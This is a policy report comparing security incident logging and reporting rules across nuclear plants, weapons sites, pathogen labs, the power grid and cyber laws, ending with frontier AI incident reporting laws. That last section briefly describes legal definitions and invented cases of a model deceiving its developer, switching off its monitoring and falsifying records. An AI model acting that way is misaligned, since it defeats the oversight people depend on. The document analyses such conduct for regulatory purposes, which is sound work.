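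Sites may also have decided that events were not notifiable. The NRC's cyber guide lets them make a preliminary assessment when signs of an attack are not obvious, for example to rule out an electrical fault. It also tells them to make the eight-hour call only if their security staff find the information credible. A site that applied these tests strictly could record a suspicious failure as a weakness in its corrective action program without notifying anyone. The guide, however, encourages sites to report early and withdraw the report if it turns out to be wrong.

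These explanations could all be true, and the available evidence does not show how much each contributed. The NRC could find out by counting the notifications in its other channels that had a cyber cause, then comparing them with the 24-hour records at a sample of plants. If the records contain many suspected attacks that sites never notified anyone about, the threshold or the sites' judgement needs attention. The comparison would probably find something because, according to the cyber guide, many of its examples come from real events at regulated facilities or from discussions with licensees about what to report. Until somebody makes the comparison, the lack of notifications is poor evidence that US plants have had no serious cyberattacks.

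### The changes proposed in 2026

The same June 2026 proposal would abolish the separate cyber notifications and direct sites to the safety or security rules, depending on which function an attack affected. The NRC would also withdraw the cyber guide. This would be simpler and would match what licensees already do. But section 73.77 requires notification of attacks that could have caused harm but did not, and of attacks by insiders, regardless of their effect. If the general rules do not clearly include these attacks, sites may stop treating them as notifiable.

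The proposal is part of an effort to cut regulation under Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025. Licensees had also complained about the 2023 reporting rules and asked for exemptions from parts of them, including some deadlines. The NRC estimates that the whole package would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. That estimate includes changes to drug testing, guard training and much else, so it doesn't show how much the reporting changes alone would save.

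#### Fewer written reports

Sites would no longer have to send a written report after a 15-minute or an eight-hour notification. The NRC argues that its own staff would go to the site promptly after an attack, and that their records and the licensee's would make a separate report unnecessary. It considers eight-hour events minor enough for an inspector to follow up at the next routine security inspection.

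The argument about attacks is reasonable, although the 15-minute deadline also covers warnings of attacks that never happen. Dropping the written report for eight-hour events is harder to justify, because a site that responded badly to a failure would have less to write than one that responded well. Sites do not have to log an event they have reported by telephone, so if staff failed to cover for a broken alarm, the site would only have to make a telephone call. If staff covered for it in time, the site would still have to log the failure with its cause, history and repairs.

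An inspector who arrived months later would have to reconstruct the event from maintenance files and staff memories. The NRC could avoid this by requiring sites to log eight-hour events once the written report is no longer required. The preamble to the proposal does not mention such a requirement.

The objection that Ohio Citizens for Responsible Energy made in 1995 about public access also applies here to any written reports that the public can read. How strong it is depends on how many of the reports contain no protected security details.

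#### Shorter retention

Sites must currently keep written reports for three years or until their licence ends, whichever is later. The NRC would change "later" to "earlier" for both reports and log records, because the current wording implies a duty to keep records after the licence ends, which the agency considers unnecessary.

The change would go well beyond fixing that problem, because it would also shorten how long sites must keep reports while they still hold a licence. A plant whose licence runs until 2050 must now keep a written report dated March 2027 until 2050, but under the proposal it could discard the report in March 2030. The NRC could have removed the duty after termination by requiring sites to keep their records only until the licence ends.

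For the log, the three years run from the last entry, so the effect depends on how a site organises it. A site with one continuous log would always have a recent last entry, so it would arguably still have to keep everything until its licence ended. A site that started a new log each year might claim that it could discard each one three years after its final entry. Discarding old logs would make it harder to spot slow patterns, such as a lock that fails every four years. It would also make the part of each entry on previous similar events less reliable, because staff can check only the records they still have.

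#### No monthly logs for classified information

Sites that handle classified information have separate reporting duties under section 95.57, including monthly logs. The NRC would abolish these logs as part of an effort to remove requirements that duplicate or conflict with the government-wide rules for contractors. In their place, it would require a call within one hour of discovering any actual or suspected loss or compromise, and a written report within 48 hours. If the site then concluded that nothing had been compromised, it would have to report that in writing within 48 hours of the conclusion.

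This keeps the NRC well informed about serious cases, but the agency would probably stop receiving reports of minor lapses, such as a safe left unlocked in a guarded room where nobody could have read the contents. The new duty would not apply to such a lapse unless the site suspected a compromise. A dozen of these lapses in the same office would be a warning, even though a single one hardly matters to a regulator.

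The NRC's proposal would also tighten one rule by adding the theft of spent fuel or high-level waste to the reporting duties for facilities. The one-hour duty for facilities does not specifically list these thefts, although the duty for shipments does.

### Whether the changes are in force

The comment period on the proposal closed on 27 July 2026, and the Code of Federal Regulations still contained the old reporting rules on 5 August. According to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*, the executive order gave the NRC 18 months to finalise its revised rules, so the deadline is about 23 November 2026.

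The NRC had finished some of this work by early November. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes an October rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the order, so the security changes were evidently not final by then. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* reports that a rule on licensing hearings followed on 3 November. Neither rule deals with security reporting.

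It is unconfirmed whether the NRC published a final security rule by December 2026. The agency planned for the rule to take effect 30 days after publication and for sites to comply within 180 days of publication. If it published the rule on 23 November 2026, the rule would take effect around 23 December and sites would have to comply by late May 2027. Anyone relying on the deadlines or retention periods described here should first check the current text of sections 73.77, 73.1200, 73.1205 and 73.1210.

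## How other high-consequence sectors set thresholds, deadlines and exemptions

When a door alarm fails at a US nuclear plant, staff log the failure if an officer covers the door in time and telephone the NRC if not. Few other sectors set the same threshold. Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens must immediately report a spill outside a safety cabinet, while a hospital with a powerful radioactive source must tell the NRC about a failed alarm only if someone tries to exploit it.

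The table compares what each set of rules requires staff to record, what they must report, how fast they must report it, and who is exempt. The entries for the power grid, Britain and the two cyber laws, and the reporting deadlines for radioactive sources, describe the rules as they stood in 2025.

| Regime | What staff record | What they report | Time limit | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
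| US nuclear weapons sites, 2024 order | Every "incident of security concern", in category A or B | Category A incidents, to a federal official | Five business days to categorise, then the same day | Lapses that neither the order nor the site's own plan lists |
| US nuclear weapons sites, 2026 order | Violations and infractions, by criteria each site sets | Loss or compromise of classified information, and some other incidents | None in the order's section on incidents | Whatever the approved site plan leaves out |
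| US laboratories with dangerous pathogens | Every entry to the areas that hold them | Theft, loss or release | Immediately, with a form within 7 days | Small amounts of toxins |
| North American power grid | Every entry to protected areas | Cyberattacks that compromise important systems, and attempts | 1 hour, or the end of the next day for attempts | Lighter rules for low-impact systems |
| British civil nuclear sites | Largely set by each site's approved plan | Intrusions, weapons, thefts, losses and damage that might affect security | 24 hours | Defence sites |
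| US radioactive sources (Part 37) | Tests and repairs of security equipment | Actual or attempted theft, sabotage or diversion; suspicious activity | Police at once, NRC within 4 hours | Sources below category 2 |
| EU cyber law (NIS2) | Left mainly to national rules | Significant incidents | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | Most small firms |
| US cyber law (CIRCIA), as proposed | Data about each reported incident | Substantial incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours, or 24 for ransoms | Many small firms; some duplicate reports |

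### When each clock starts

The time limits are hard to compare because they start at different moments. Suppose a worker notices something wrong at 9 a.m. on Monday and tells the security office at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The office concludes at 9 a.m. on Friday that it was a real incident.

A pathogen laboratory would have had to call on Monday, because its duty starts on discovery. A British nuclear site would have had until Tuesday morning, or until Wednesday morning if its 24 hours start only when the security office learns of the event. A power company would have had the latest deadline, 10 a.m. on Friday, despite its one-hour limit, because the hour starts only when the company determines that an incident is reportable.

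Under the 2024 order for weapons sites, the time allowed for categorising an event ran from when the site's incident office heard about it. The office in this example could have taken until the following Tuesday, but because it categorised the event on Friday, it would have had to report it that day.

### US nuclear weapons sites

The Department of Energy owns the laboratories and factories that make US nuclear weapons, and contractors run most of them. The NRC does not regulate this work. The department writes its own orders into the contracts, and it has replaced the rules on security incidents twice in less than two years.

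The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program Management Operations* (2024) sorted incidents by the importance of what was at stake. Category A incidents were reported to a federal official and entered in a national database. Category B incidents did not have to be reported beyond the site's designated security authority, who could be a contractor's employee.

| Category A | Category B |
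|---|---|
| Theft, loss or possible compromise of classified material | Careless storage of classified material, with little chance that anyone saw it |
| A lost key or badge that gives direct access to weapon-usable material | An unsecured door to an area approved for such material |
| Deliberate tampering with a security barrier | An intrusion alarm that failed without an adequate response or substitute |
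| An unauthorised drone over restricted airspace | An unauthorised drone over the department's other land |

A commercial power plant would have to call the regulator within eight hours if an alarm failed and guards did not cover it, but a contractor at a weapons site could record the same failure only in its own tracking system. If guards covered the failed alarm, the failure did not match the order's example, so a site might not have treated it as an incident. This is surprising, because weapons sites hold more dangerous material. But the department assigns federal officials to oversee its sites, so it depends less on telephone calls than the NRC does.

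Some of the order's provisions made it harder to play down an incident. Staff who were still unsure of the category after five business days had to report the incident at the highest category that might apply. They also had to judge a loss of classified material by the facts at the time of the loss. If someone left a secret document in a canteen overnight and a colleague with the right clearance found it in the morning, the site could not use that outcome to justify a lower category. Deliberate breaches went into the national database whatever their category.

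The 2024 order was partly a response to inconsistent reporting. In 2019 EFCOG, an association of the department's contractors, compared incident programmes at its members' sites and found that they categorised events differently. EFCOG's *Incidents of Security Concern Update* (2023), a presentation on the planned rewrite, said the rewrite's main purpose was to stop sites from reporting similar or even identical events differently.

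The Department of Energy cancelled that order on 5 August 2026. The department's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026) replaces eight security orders with one and reduces the rules on incidents to two paragraphs. A violation is now an event in which something was lost or compromised, or may have been. An infraction is a breach of procedure that caused no loss but could lead to one if not corrected. Each site's security authority writes the detailed criteria, and a federal official approves them as part of the site's security plan.

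The two paragraphs contain no deadline, although a site's plan or another rule may set one. An older, undated Department of Energy notice gave sites 24 hours to decide whether a suspected incident was real, while the 2024 order allowed five business days.

The new definitions also may not cover some events. A worn-out alarm switch could fall outside both, because it is not a breach of procedure and need not lead to a loss. The same is true of a protester who cuts a fence and gets no further. The 2024 order put events like the protester's in a separate class that required notification but no formal inquiry. Under the 2026 order, a site that wants to capture them has to include them in its own criteria.

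The duty to notify the federal official of "all violations and infractions involving unclassified controlled nuclear information" is also ambiguous. A site could read it as covering every violation, or only those that involve such information. The practical difference may be small for classified material, because contractors must report its loss under a separate government-wide rule.

The case for the change is that a physics laboratory and a nuclear weapons plant face different threats, so using a single list for both wastes effort. The Department of Energy says it wants to replace "one-size-fits-all methods" with ones that fit the risk. The approved plan is also legally enforceable, so a site cannot ignore its own criteria. But the department has dropped most of the common definitions it adopted in 2024 to make sites' reports comparable. A federal official who approves one site's criteria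 may not know how strict another site's are, and a national count of incidents will mean less if each site decides what to count.

The department had been moving in this direction for at least a year. Its August 2025 order for its civilian nuclear energy office already relied on security plans tailored to each site (Department of Energy, 2025).

The 2024 rules may still apply at some sites, because cancelling an order does not change existing contracts. Fermilab, a physics laboratory in Illinois that does no weapons work, added the new order to its contract on 18 August 2026 and removed several older ones. To find out which rules a weapons site follows, an inspector has to read its contract as well as the order.

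### Laboratories with dangerous pathogens

The US government keeps a list of "select agents", which are viruses, bacteria and toxins that could seriously harm people, animals or crops. Ebola virus, anthrax and ricin are on it. Laboratories that hold select agents must register with a programme run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture.

42 CFR 73.17 requires laboratories to record every entry into areas that hold select agents, which produces a log of access rather than of incidents. The Code of Federal Regulations (2005) already required the record to include the person's name, the name of any escort, and the date and time. Laboratories must also keep inventories, and the Code's *Incident response* section requires a written plan for handling inventory discrepancies.

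The Federal Select Agent Program defines three triggers for a report: theft, loss and release. A theft is the unauthorised taking of material, and a loss is a failure to account for it. A release either exposes a worker or gets past the primary barriers of the containment area, such as a safety cabinet. It must be reported even if nobody falls ill and the material stays in the building.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of theft, loss, or release* requires a laboratory to notify the programme of any such event immediately, by telephone, fax or email, and to send a form within seven days. The laboratory must also tell the police about a theft or loss. The first message must estimate how much material is missing or escaped, and when this happened. For a release, the laboratory must also state how many people it may have exposed. It must report a theft or loss even if staff recover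 the material or identify the thief.

The rules handle access-control failures differently. Staff must immediately tell the laboratory's responsible official about lost keys, suspicious visitors or signs that someone has altered the inventory. The official need not report these to the government unless they amount to a theft, loss or release, or another rule applies. For example, the reporting rule covers a spilled sample but does not by itself require a report about a freezer-room door left open all weekend.

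### The North American power grid

Power companies in the United States and most of Canada follow standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body that the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees. Its CIP standards protect the computers that control the grid. CIP-006 covers physical access to those computers and CIP-008 covers cyber incidents.

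For the more important systems, CIP-006-6 requires a record of each authorised person who enters without an escort, with the date and time. It doesn't require exit times for these people, so the log alone may not show who was inside at a given moment. For visitors, companies must record the first entry and last exit of the day. If monitoring detects an unauthorised entry, an alarm must reach the company's incident responders within 15 minutes.

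Companies need to keep these access logs for only 90 days, while nuclear plants keep theirs for three years or more. If a company discovered in June that someone had tampered with a controller in January, it might have no record of who had been in the room. A company that investigates slow or careful intruders would benefit from keeping its logs longer.

Under CIP-008-6, a company has one hour to report an incident that compromised or disrupted an important system or its electronic defences, and until the end of the next calendar day to report an attempt to do so. Both periods begin when the company determines what happened, and the standard sets no deadline for that determination. Reports go to the industry's information-sharing centre and, in the United States, to the federal cybersecurity agency. They cover the effect of the attack, its method and how far the intruder got. The company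 must send an update within seven days of learning something new.

Each company writes its own criteria for an "attempt". Some discretion is sensible, because automated programs probe internet-connected systems too often for each probe to be worth reporting. But a company can also set the threshold so high that it reports hardly anything. In 2022 NERC opened a project to revise this threshold.

### British civil nuclear sites

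The Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003 require British civil nuclear sites to report security events to the Office for Nuclear Regulation as soon as practicable, and within 24 hours. These events include intrusions, explosives and firearms, theft or loss of nuclear material, and the loss or disclosure of sensitive information. Sites must also report attempted and suspected events, so they need not confirm that an intruder got in before reporting.

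It also includes damage to buildings or equipment that might affect security. The words "might affect" work much like "could have" in the American log rule, but a British site reports the event directly to the regulator. If vandals smashed a camera on the perimeter fence, a site would struggle to argue that the damage could not affect security. The case of a camera that failed from age is less clear, because wear may not count as damage.

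The single deadline is simpler than the American scale of 15 minutes to eight hours, because supervisors don't have to work out during an emergency which deadline applies. But a site could meet it by reporting an armed attack the next morning, so prompt reporting depends largely on the phrase "as soon as practicable".

The regulations cover internal records in less detail. The regulator approves a security plan for each site and can use it to require whatever logs the site needs. As with the new American order for weapons sites, an inspector cannot tell from the regulations alone what a particular log should contain.

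### Radioactive sources

Hospitals, universities and engineering firms use radioactive sources that a thief could turn into a dirty bomb, a device that spreads contamination. Part 37 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) rules covers 16 radioactive materials in amounts above set thresholds, divided into category 1, the most dangerous, and category 2, the next most dangerous. According to the NRC (2026), the United States has about 80,000 such quantities.

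The licensee must call the police immediately if an unauthorised entry leads to an actual or attempted theft, sabotage or diversion. It must then notify the NRC, or the state regulator where a state has taken over the NRC's role, within four hours of discovery, and follow up with a written report within 30 days. It must also assess suspicious activity and tell the police where appropriate.

The closest thing Part 37 has to the nuclear plants' incident log is a record of tests and repairs of alarms and other security equipment. If a hospital's alarm fails and nobody breaks in, the failure should appear in that record, but the hospital does not have to analyse the cause or check whether the same thing has happened before.

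In April 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed eight sets of changes to Part 37 as part of the deregulation that Executive Order 14300 began. None would directly change theft reporting, but two would affect how soon a licensee discovers a theft.

The first change would end weekly checks that category 2 radioactive sources are still there. The NRC introduced the checks to limit how long an insider's theft could go unnoticed. It now argues that workers handle many of these sources every day, such as the radiography cameras used to inspect welds, and that other rules already require licensees to detect unauthorised removal. That is convincing for a camera in daily use but less so for one stored between contracts, because an insider who knew how to avoid the alarm might have weeks before anyone noticed the theft.

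The other change would abolish the required programme of maintenance and testing. The NRC reasons that normal use exercises security systems, and that licensees would repair faults because faults weaken their ability to detect intruders. But an alarm that should sound only when someone breaks in may give no sign that it has stopped working. In the earlier example of the vital-area door, the guard discovered that the alarm had failed only because he ran a routine check. The change would also remove the specific duty that generates licensees' test and repair records.

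A four-hour deadline that starts at discovery gives little protection if discovery takes a month. Comments on the proposal closed on 11 May 2026. Whether the NRC has adopted the proposal is unconfirmed, so licensees should check the current text of sections 37.49, 37.51 and 37.57.

### General cyber-incident laws

The EU's NIS2 directive covers energy, transport, health, digital services and other important sectors. An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. Reporting a near miss is voluntary.

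This staged approach lets an organisation send the early warning before it understands the event, because the warning has to include little more than the fact that something has happened and whether it looks malicious. The NRC handles the problem of reporting early by letting licensees withdraw reports.

In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires covered organisations to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties take effect only once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a final rule. CISA proposed a rule in 2024 and estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organisations. It then missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026. Whether CISA had issued the rule by late 2026 is unconfirmed,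 so the duties may not yet be in force.

### Why the same exemptions keep appearing

#### Small quantities

Regulators exempt small amounts because a thief could do less harm with them and because there are many small holders. The thresholds vary widely. The 2024 weapons-site order made missing live ammunition a category A incident at 100 rounds, while commercial nuclear sites must log finds of more than five unauthorised rounds.

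A facility that is exempt from one rule may still be subject to another. A laboratory with 10 grams of plutonium is exempt from the notification and logging duties described earlier, but it is still subject to *Reports of loss or theft or attempted theft or unauthorized production* in the Code of Federal Regulations, which has a threshold of one gram.

A thief can also evade a quantity threshold by stealing several small amounts. The 2026 order for weapons sites therefore requires planners to consider "roll-up", where an attacker gathers enough low-category material in one place to make a higher category. This calculation would not work for a living pathogen, because a thief could grow more from a tiny sample, so the select-agent rules exempt small amounts of toxins but not of live virus. Model weights are like the virus in this respect, because a thief needs only one complete copy.

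#### No malicious intent

Separating accidents from attacks lets authorities concentrate on attacks. Under the 2024 weapons-site order, small amounts of weapon-usable material found in the wrong place fell into category B if they were still under federal control and nothing suggested malice.

The weakness is that staff must judge intent early, when they know least, and an insider would try to make a theft look like a mistake. The pathogen rule avoids this problem by making theft and loss reportable on the same terms, so a laboratory must report a missing vial whether it suspects theft or a clerical error.

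#### The incident was contained

If staff dealt with a failure before anyone could exploit it, the regulator usually has nothing urgent to do. Exempting such cases also rewards a quick response, though the commercial nuclear rules still require a log entry.

Recovery is a poor reason to exempt a loss, because someone may have opened a vial or photographed a document before it was recovered. Both the pathogen rule and the 2024 weapons-site order disregarded recovery for this reason.

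#### A police investigation

An internal inquiry can warn a suspect or spoil evidence. Under the 2024 order, an inquiry official at a weapons site who suspected a crime or a foreign agent had to stop the inquiry, record what was known and pass the case to a federal official. The site could resume only if investigators handed the case back.

This kind of hold delays the site's inquiry but need not delay its notification. Public disclosure can be delayed separately. Under US securities rules, for example, a listed company can delay announcing a serious cyber incident if the Attorney General finds that the announcement would endanger national security or public safety. An organisation that cites a police request to explain a gap in its log should be able to show whether the police asked it to delay its inquiry, its notification or public disclosure. A restricted entry with the date and a case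 number would usually protect the investigation as well as leaving the incident out of the log.

#### Duplicate reports

Reporting one event to several agencies takes time when staff are busiest. CISA's proposed rule would excuse organisations from reporting to CISA if they send a substantially similar report to another federal agency on a similar timetable, and that agency has an agreement with CISA to share it. Without such an agreement, each agency might assume that another had the report.

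Under the 2024 weapons-site order, by contrast, a report did not replace any other. One event could also require calls to counterintelligence staff, the inspector general, the cybersecurity centre or the emergency office. The Department of Energy did let sites report related finds together. If a site searched its network for misfiled secrets under an approved plan and found 40 documents, it could report them as one incident. This removes a reason not to search, but a single entry in an incident count may then represent 40 failures.

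### Harm or failure as the trigger

A harm-based trigger requires a report when something bad has happened, such as a theft, an injury or a power cut. A failure-based trigger requires one when a protection stops working, whatever the result. The Federal Select Agent Program's pathogen figures for 2024 show how much difference the choice of trigger can make within one programme.

| Trigger | Reports in 2024 | What followed |
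|---|---|---|
| Theft | 0 | |
| Loss | 9 | Staff recovered one; the other eight were record-keeping problems |
| Release | 273 | No illness, death or spread outside a laboratory |

Theft is the trigger closest to one based on harm, and it produced no reports. A wrong count is enough to require a loss report, and a failed barrier or an exposed worker is enough to require a release report. If laboratories had to report releases only when someone fell ill, the programme would have received no release reports in 2024. It would also have learned of any infection days or weeks late, after symptoms appeared.

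The reporting workload seems modest, at an average of about 1.2 reports for each of the 230 organisations registered with the programme at the end of the year. But the programme also referred all nine losses to the FBI, and none turned out to involve material that was still missing. A failure-based rule therefore takes up investigators' time as well as that of the staff who fill in the forms.

The number of reports a year has risen about 13-fold since the programme's early years. The health and agriculture departments, HHS and USDA, told Congress that they had received 83 reports of theft, loss or release between February 2003 and December 2006, or about 21 a year. Their investigations confirmed five releases and no thefts or losses. The 2024 total was 282. Much of the rise probably reflects a greater willingness to report, or a broader understanding of what counts as a release, rather than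 more carelessness, though the totals cannot show how much.

A harm-based trigger for reporting failed in the power grid sector. Until 2021, CIP-008 required companies to report a cyber incident only if it compromised or disrupted a task needed to keep the grid reliable. They reported none in 2015 or 2016. When FERC ordered a broader rule in 2018, it noted that a federal response team had dealt with 59 cyber incidents in the energy sector in 2016. The comparison is rough, because the energy sector includes oil and gas and many of the 59 may have been minor. But FERC concluded that the old threshold was hiding the threat, so companies must now report attempts as well.

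A broader trigger does not guarantee reports. No nuclear plant has reported anything under the NRC's cyber rule, although it covers attacks that could have caused harm. Someone still has to notice the failure and decide that it qualifies. The pathogen rule probably works well partly because a spill is easier to recognise than a suspicious login.

Broad triggers can also produce so many reports that nobody reads them. The NRC responded in 1991 by moving minor events from telephone reports to the log. For a facility designing its own rules, the safest combination is probably to log every failure of a protection, including those that staff compensated for in time, and to report promptly any loss of control over the dangerous material, even if nobody has been harmed and the material has since been found.

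## What frontier AI developers must report today

Frontier AI developers do not have to keep anything like a nuclear plant's incident log. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require them to report serious incidents, but not to keep a running record of failures that caused no harm. If a developer found a server room unlocked, posted a guard and replaced the lock, these laws would not require it to report or record the failure.

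As of December 2026, only the Californian and EU laws are in force.

| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting | When the time starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that make this a reasonable belief |
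| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer has facts that make this a reasonable belief |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Not compared here |

All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

### Who has to report

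The state laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones can be fined for failing to. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also limits fines to large developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has the same maximums as New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort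 to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

SB 53 names no start date, so it took effect on 1 January 2026 under California's default rule. Its reporting section, section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, still had its original wording in May 2026, according to a copy on the legal website Counsel Stack. It is unconfirmed whether California has amended the section since then, so the current text is worth checking before relying on it. New York settled the final text of the RAISE Act in March 2026. Public.Law's copy of one section, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, still gave 1 January 2027 as the effective date when checked in October.

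### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three state laws share one definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
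4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

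The table applies the definition to some invented events.

| Event | Critical safety incident? |
|---|---|
| A hacker copies the weights of an unreleased model, and nobody is hurt | No |
| Staff find the weights on an unprotected server, with no sign that anyone took them | No |
| Someone uses stolen weights to make a poison, which injures one person | Yes |
| During ordinary work, a model switches off its monitoring and falsifies the record | Only if this also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
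| A model deceives its developer in a test of whether it would, and nobody is hurt | No |

The first row is the most surprising, given how much the weights are worth to a lab. The theft of a model worth several billion dollars would probably not fit the second category, which requires the model itself to be doing something dangerous. A pathogen laboratory, by contrast, must report a missing vial immediately.

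A theft can also become reportable long after it happens. If a thief copies a model in January and someone uses it to make a weapon that injures a person in November, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only then. By that time the developer may have deleted the access records that would show how the thief got in, and it may never learn that the weapon's maker used its model.

The whistleblower part of California's act uses a wider definition, in which the first category also includes unauthorised access to weights that results in damage to or loss of property. This definition helps to decide which employees the act protects, but it does not widen the company's duty to report.

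### How the deadlines differ

When the time limit starts can matter more than how long it is. Suppose a developer's staff learn enough on 1 March to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, but do not confirm it until 20 March. Under the New York and Illinois laws, the report is due on 4 March. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March, which would give it until 4 April.

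Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) also describes the California law as requiring a report only when an incident has definitely occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's approach for New York, but legislators secured the shorter deadline and the "reasonable belief" test. SB 53 does not define discovery or say whose knowledge counts, whereas the nuclear rules try to do so with the term "cognizant individual".

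The 24-hour deadline has a different weakness. It applies only to events that already meet the definition of a "critical safety incident" and also pose an imminent risk. Read literally, the rule would not cover a developer that learned a criminal group had stolen its weights and planned to use them the following week, because nobody had yet been hurt. Any sensible company would call the police anyway, but these laws would not clearly require it to.

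### What a report has to contain

The California and New York reporting forms ask for four things:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a model.

Illinois asks for the same information, according to an earlier version of its law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In California, the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services; in New York, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services; and in Illinois, to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

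An entry in a nuclear plant's log contains much more than California requires in a developer's report. The developer does not have to give the cause of the incident, say whether anything similar has happened before or describe what it has done to prevent a repeat. It also does not have to say when it discovered the incident, so California's office cannot tell from the required items whether the report met the 15-day deadline. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

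Members of the public can file reports too. This could be useful when a model harms another company, which may know about the incident before the developer does. But the agencies have to review only the developers' reports.

The public will see very little of this, because incident reports are exempt from public records laws and the agencies publish only anonymised totals and summaries. California's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later. If California's report shows no incidents, that will not prove that its AI companies had no serious security failures, for the same reason that the lack of notifications under the nuclear cyber rule did not prove this for nuclear plants. A theft of model weights that hurt nobody would be missing from the total even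 if every company had obeyed the law.

### The EU's duties

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. It also requires adequate cybersecurity for the models and the hardware they run on. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws.

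The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, adds specific deadlines. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign and must show that it complies in another way.

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
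| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A fatality | 10 days |
| Grave damage to property, the environment, people's health or their fundamental rights | 15 days |

The five-day deadline is the clearest difference from the state laws. If a developer discovered on a Monday that someone had copied its weights, and nobody had been hurt, it would have to tell the European AI Office by Saturday but would not have to tell California. Unusually, a stolen model requires a faster report than a death. That may be because a stolen model can still cause more harm, so an early warning is more useful.

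The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. According to Kodama and Chen, the reports must include a root cause analysis, the chain of events, any patterns the developer has found while monitoring its models, and the corrective measures it has taken or recommends. A nuclear log entry contains similar information, but the AI reporting requirement covers far fewer events.

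The European Commission was due to begin enforcing these duties in August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

### Why none of this amounts to a log

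The EU comes closest to requiring a log, because developers must track and document serious incidents as well as report them. This duty does not cover ordinary failures, such as a monitoring system that stops working overnight or an employee who keeps access to model weights after changing jobs, unless they lead to a serious incident.

The state laws require large developers to send the authorities regular summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries could mention failures, but they are judgements about what might go wrong, and a developer could write one without listing anything that has gone wrong. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, July 2026) also points out that a company has an incentive to assess less if its duty to report depends on its own risk assessments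 and the law sets no minimum standard for them.

The rules on keeping documents do not fill the gap either.

| Law | What the developer must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Information it has removed from documents that the law requires it to publish | 5 years |
| SB 315, earlier version | The full report of its independent audit | As long as a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years |
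| EU Code of Practice | Documentation on serious incidents | At least 5 years |

The five-year rule in the state laws applies to published documents, such as safety frameworks, from which a developer has removed trade secrets or security details. The laws do not require a developer to keep its alarm records, its investigation files or a copy of the report it sent to the state. If staff investigate a suspected breach and decide that it is not reportable, they do not have to keep a record of that decision either. A nuclear plant, by contrast, must usually log an event that falls just short of requiring notification.

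Other laws may require some of these records. General cyber-incident rules cover some AI companies, and a company that expects a lawsuit usually has to preserve evidence. But these duties vary with the company and the event, so they would not produce a complete or consistent log.

### What developers have promised

Each large developer must publish a safety framework that covers how it secures unreleased weights and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Under SB 53, breaking a promise in the framework carries the same maximum fine as failing to report an incident. A developer could therefore make keeping a log an enforceable duty by promising in its framework to keep one. Doing so would expose it to a legal risk that its competitors had avoided, so vague promises are likely.

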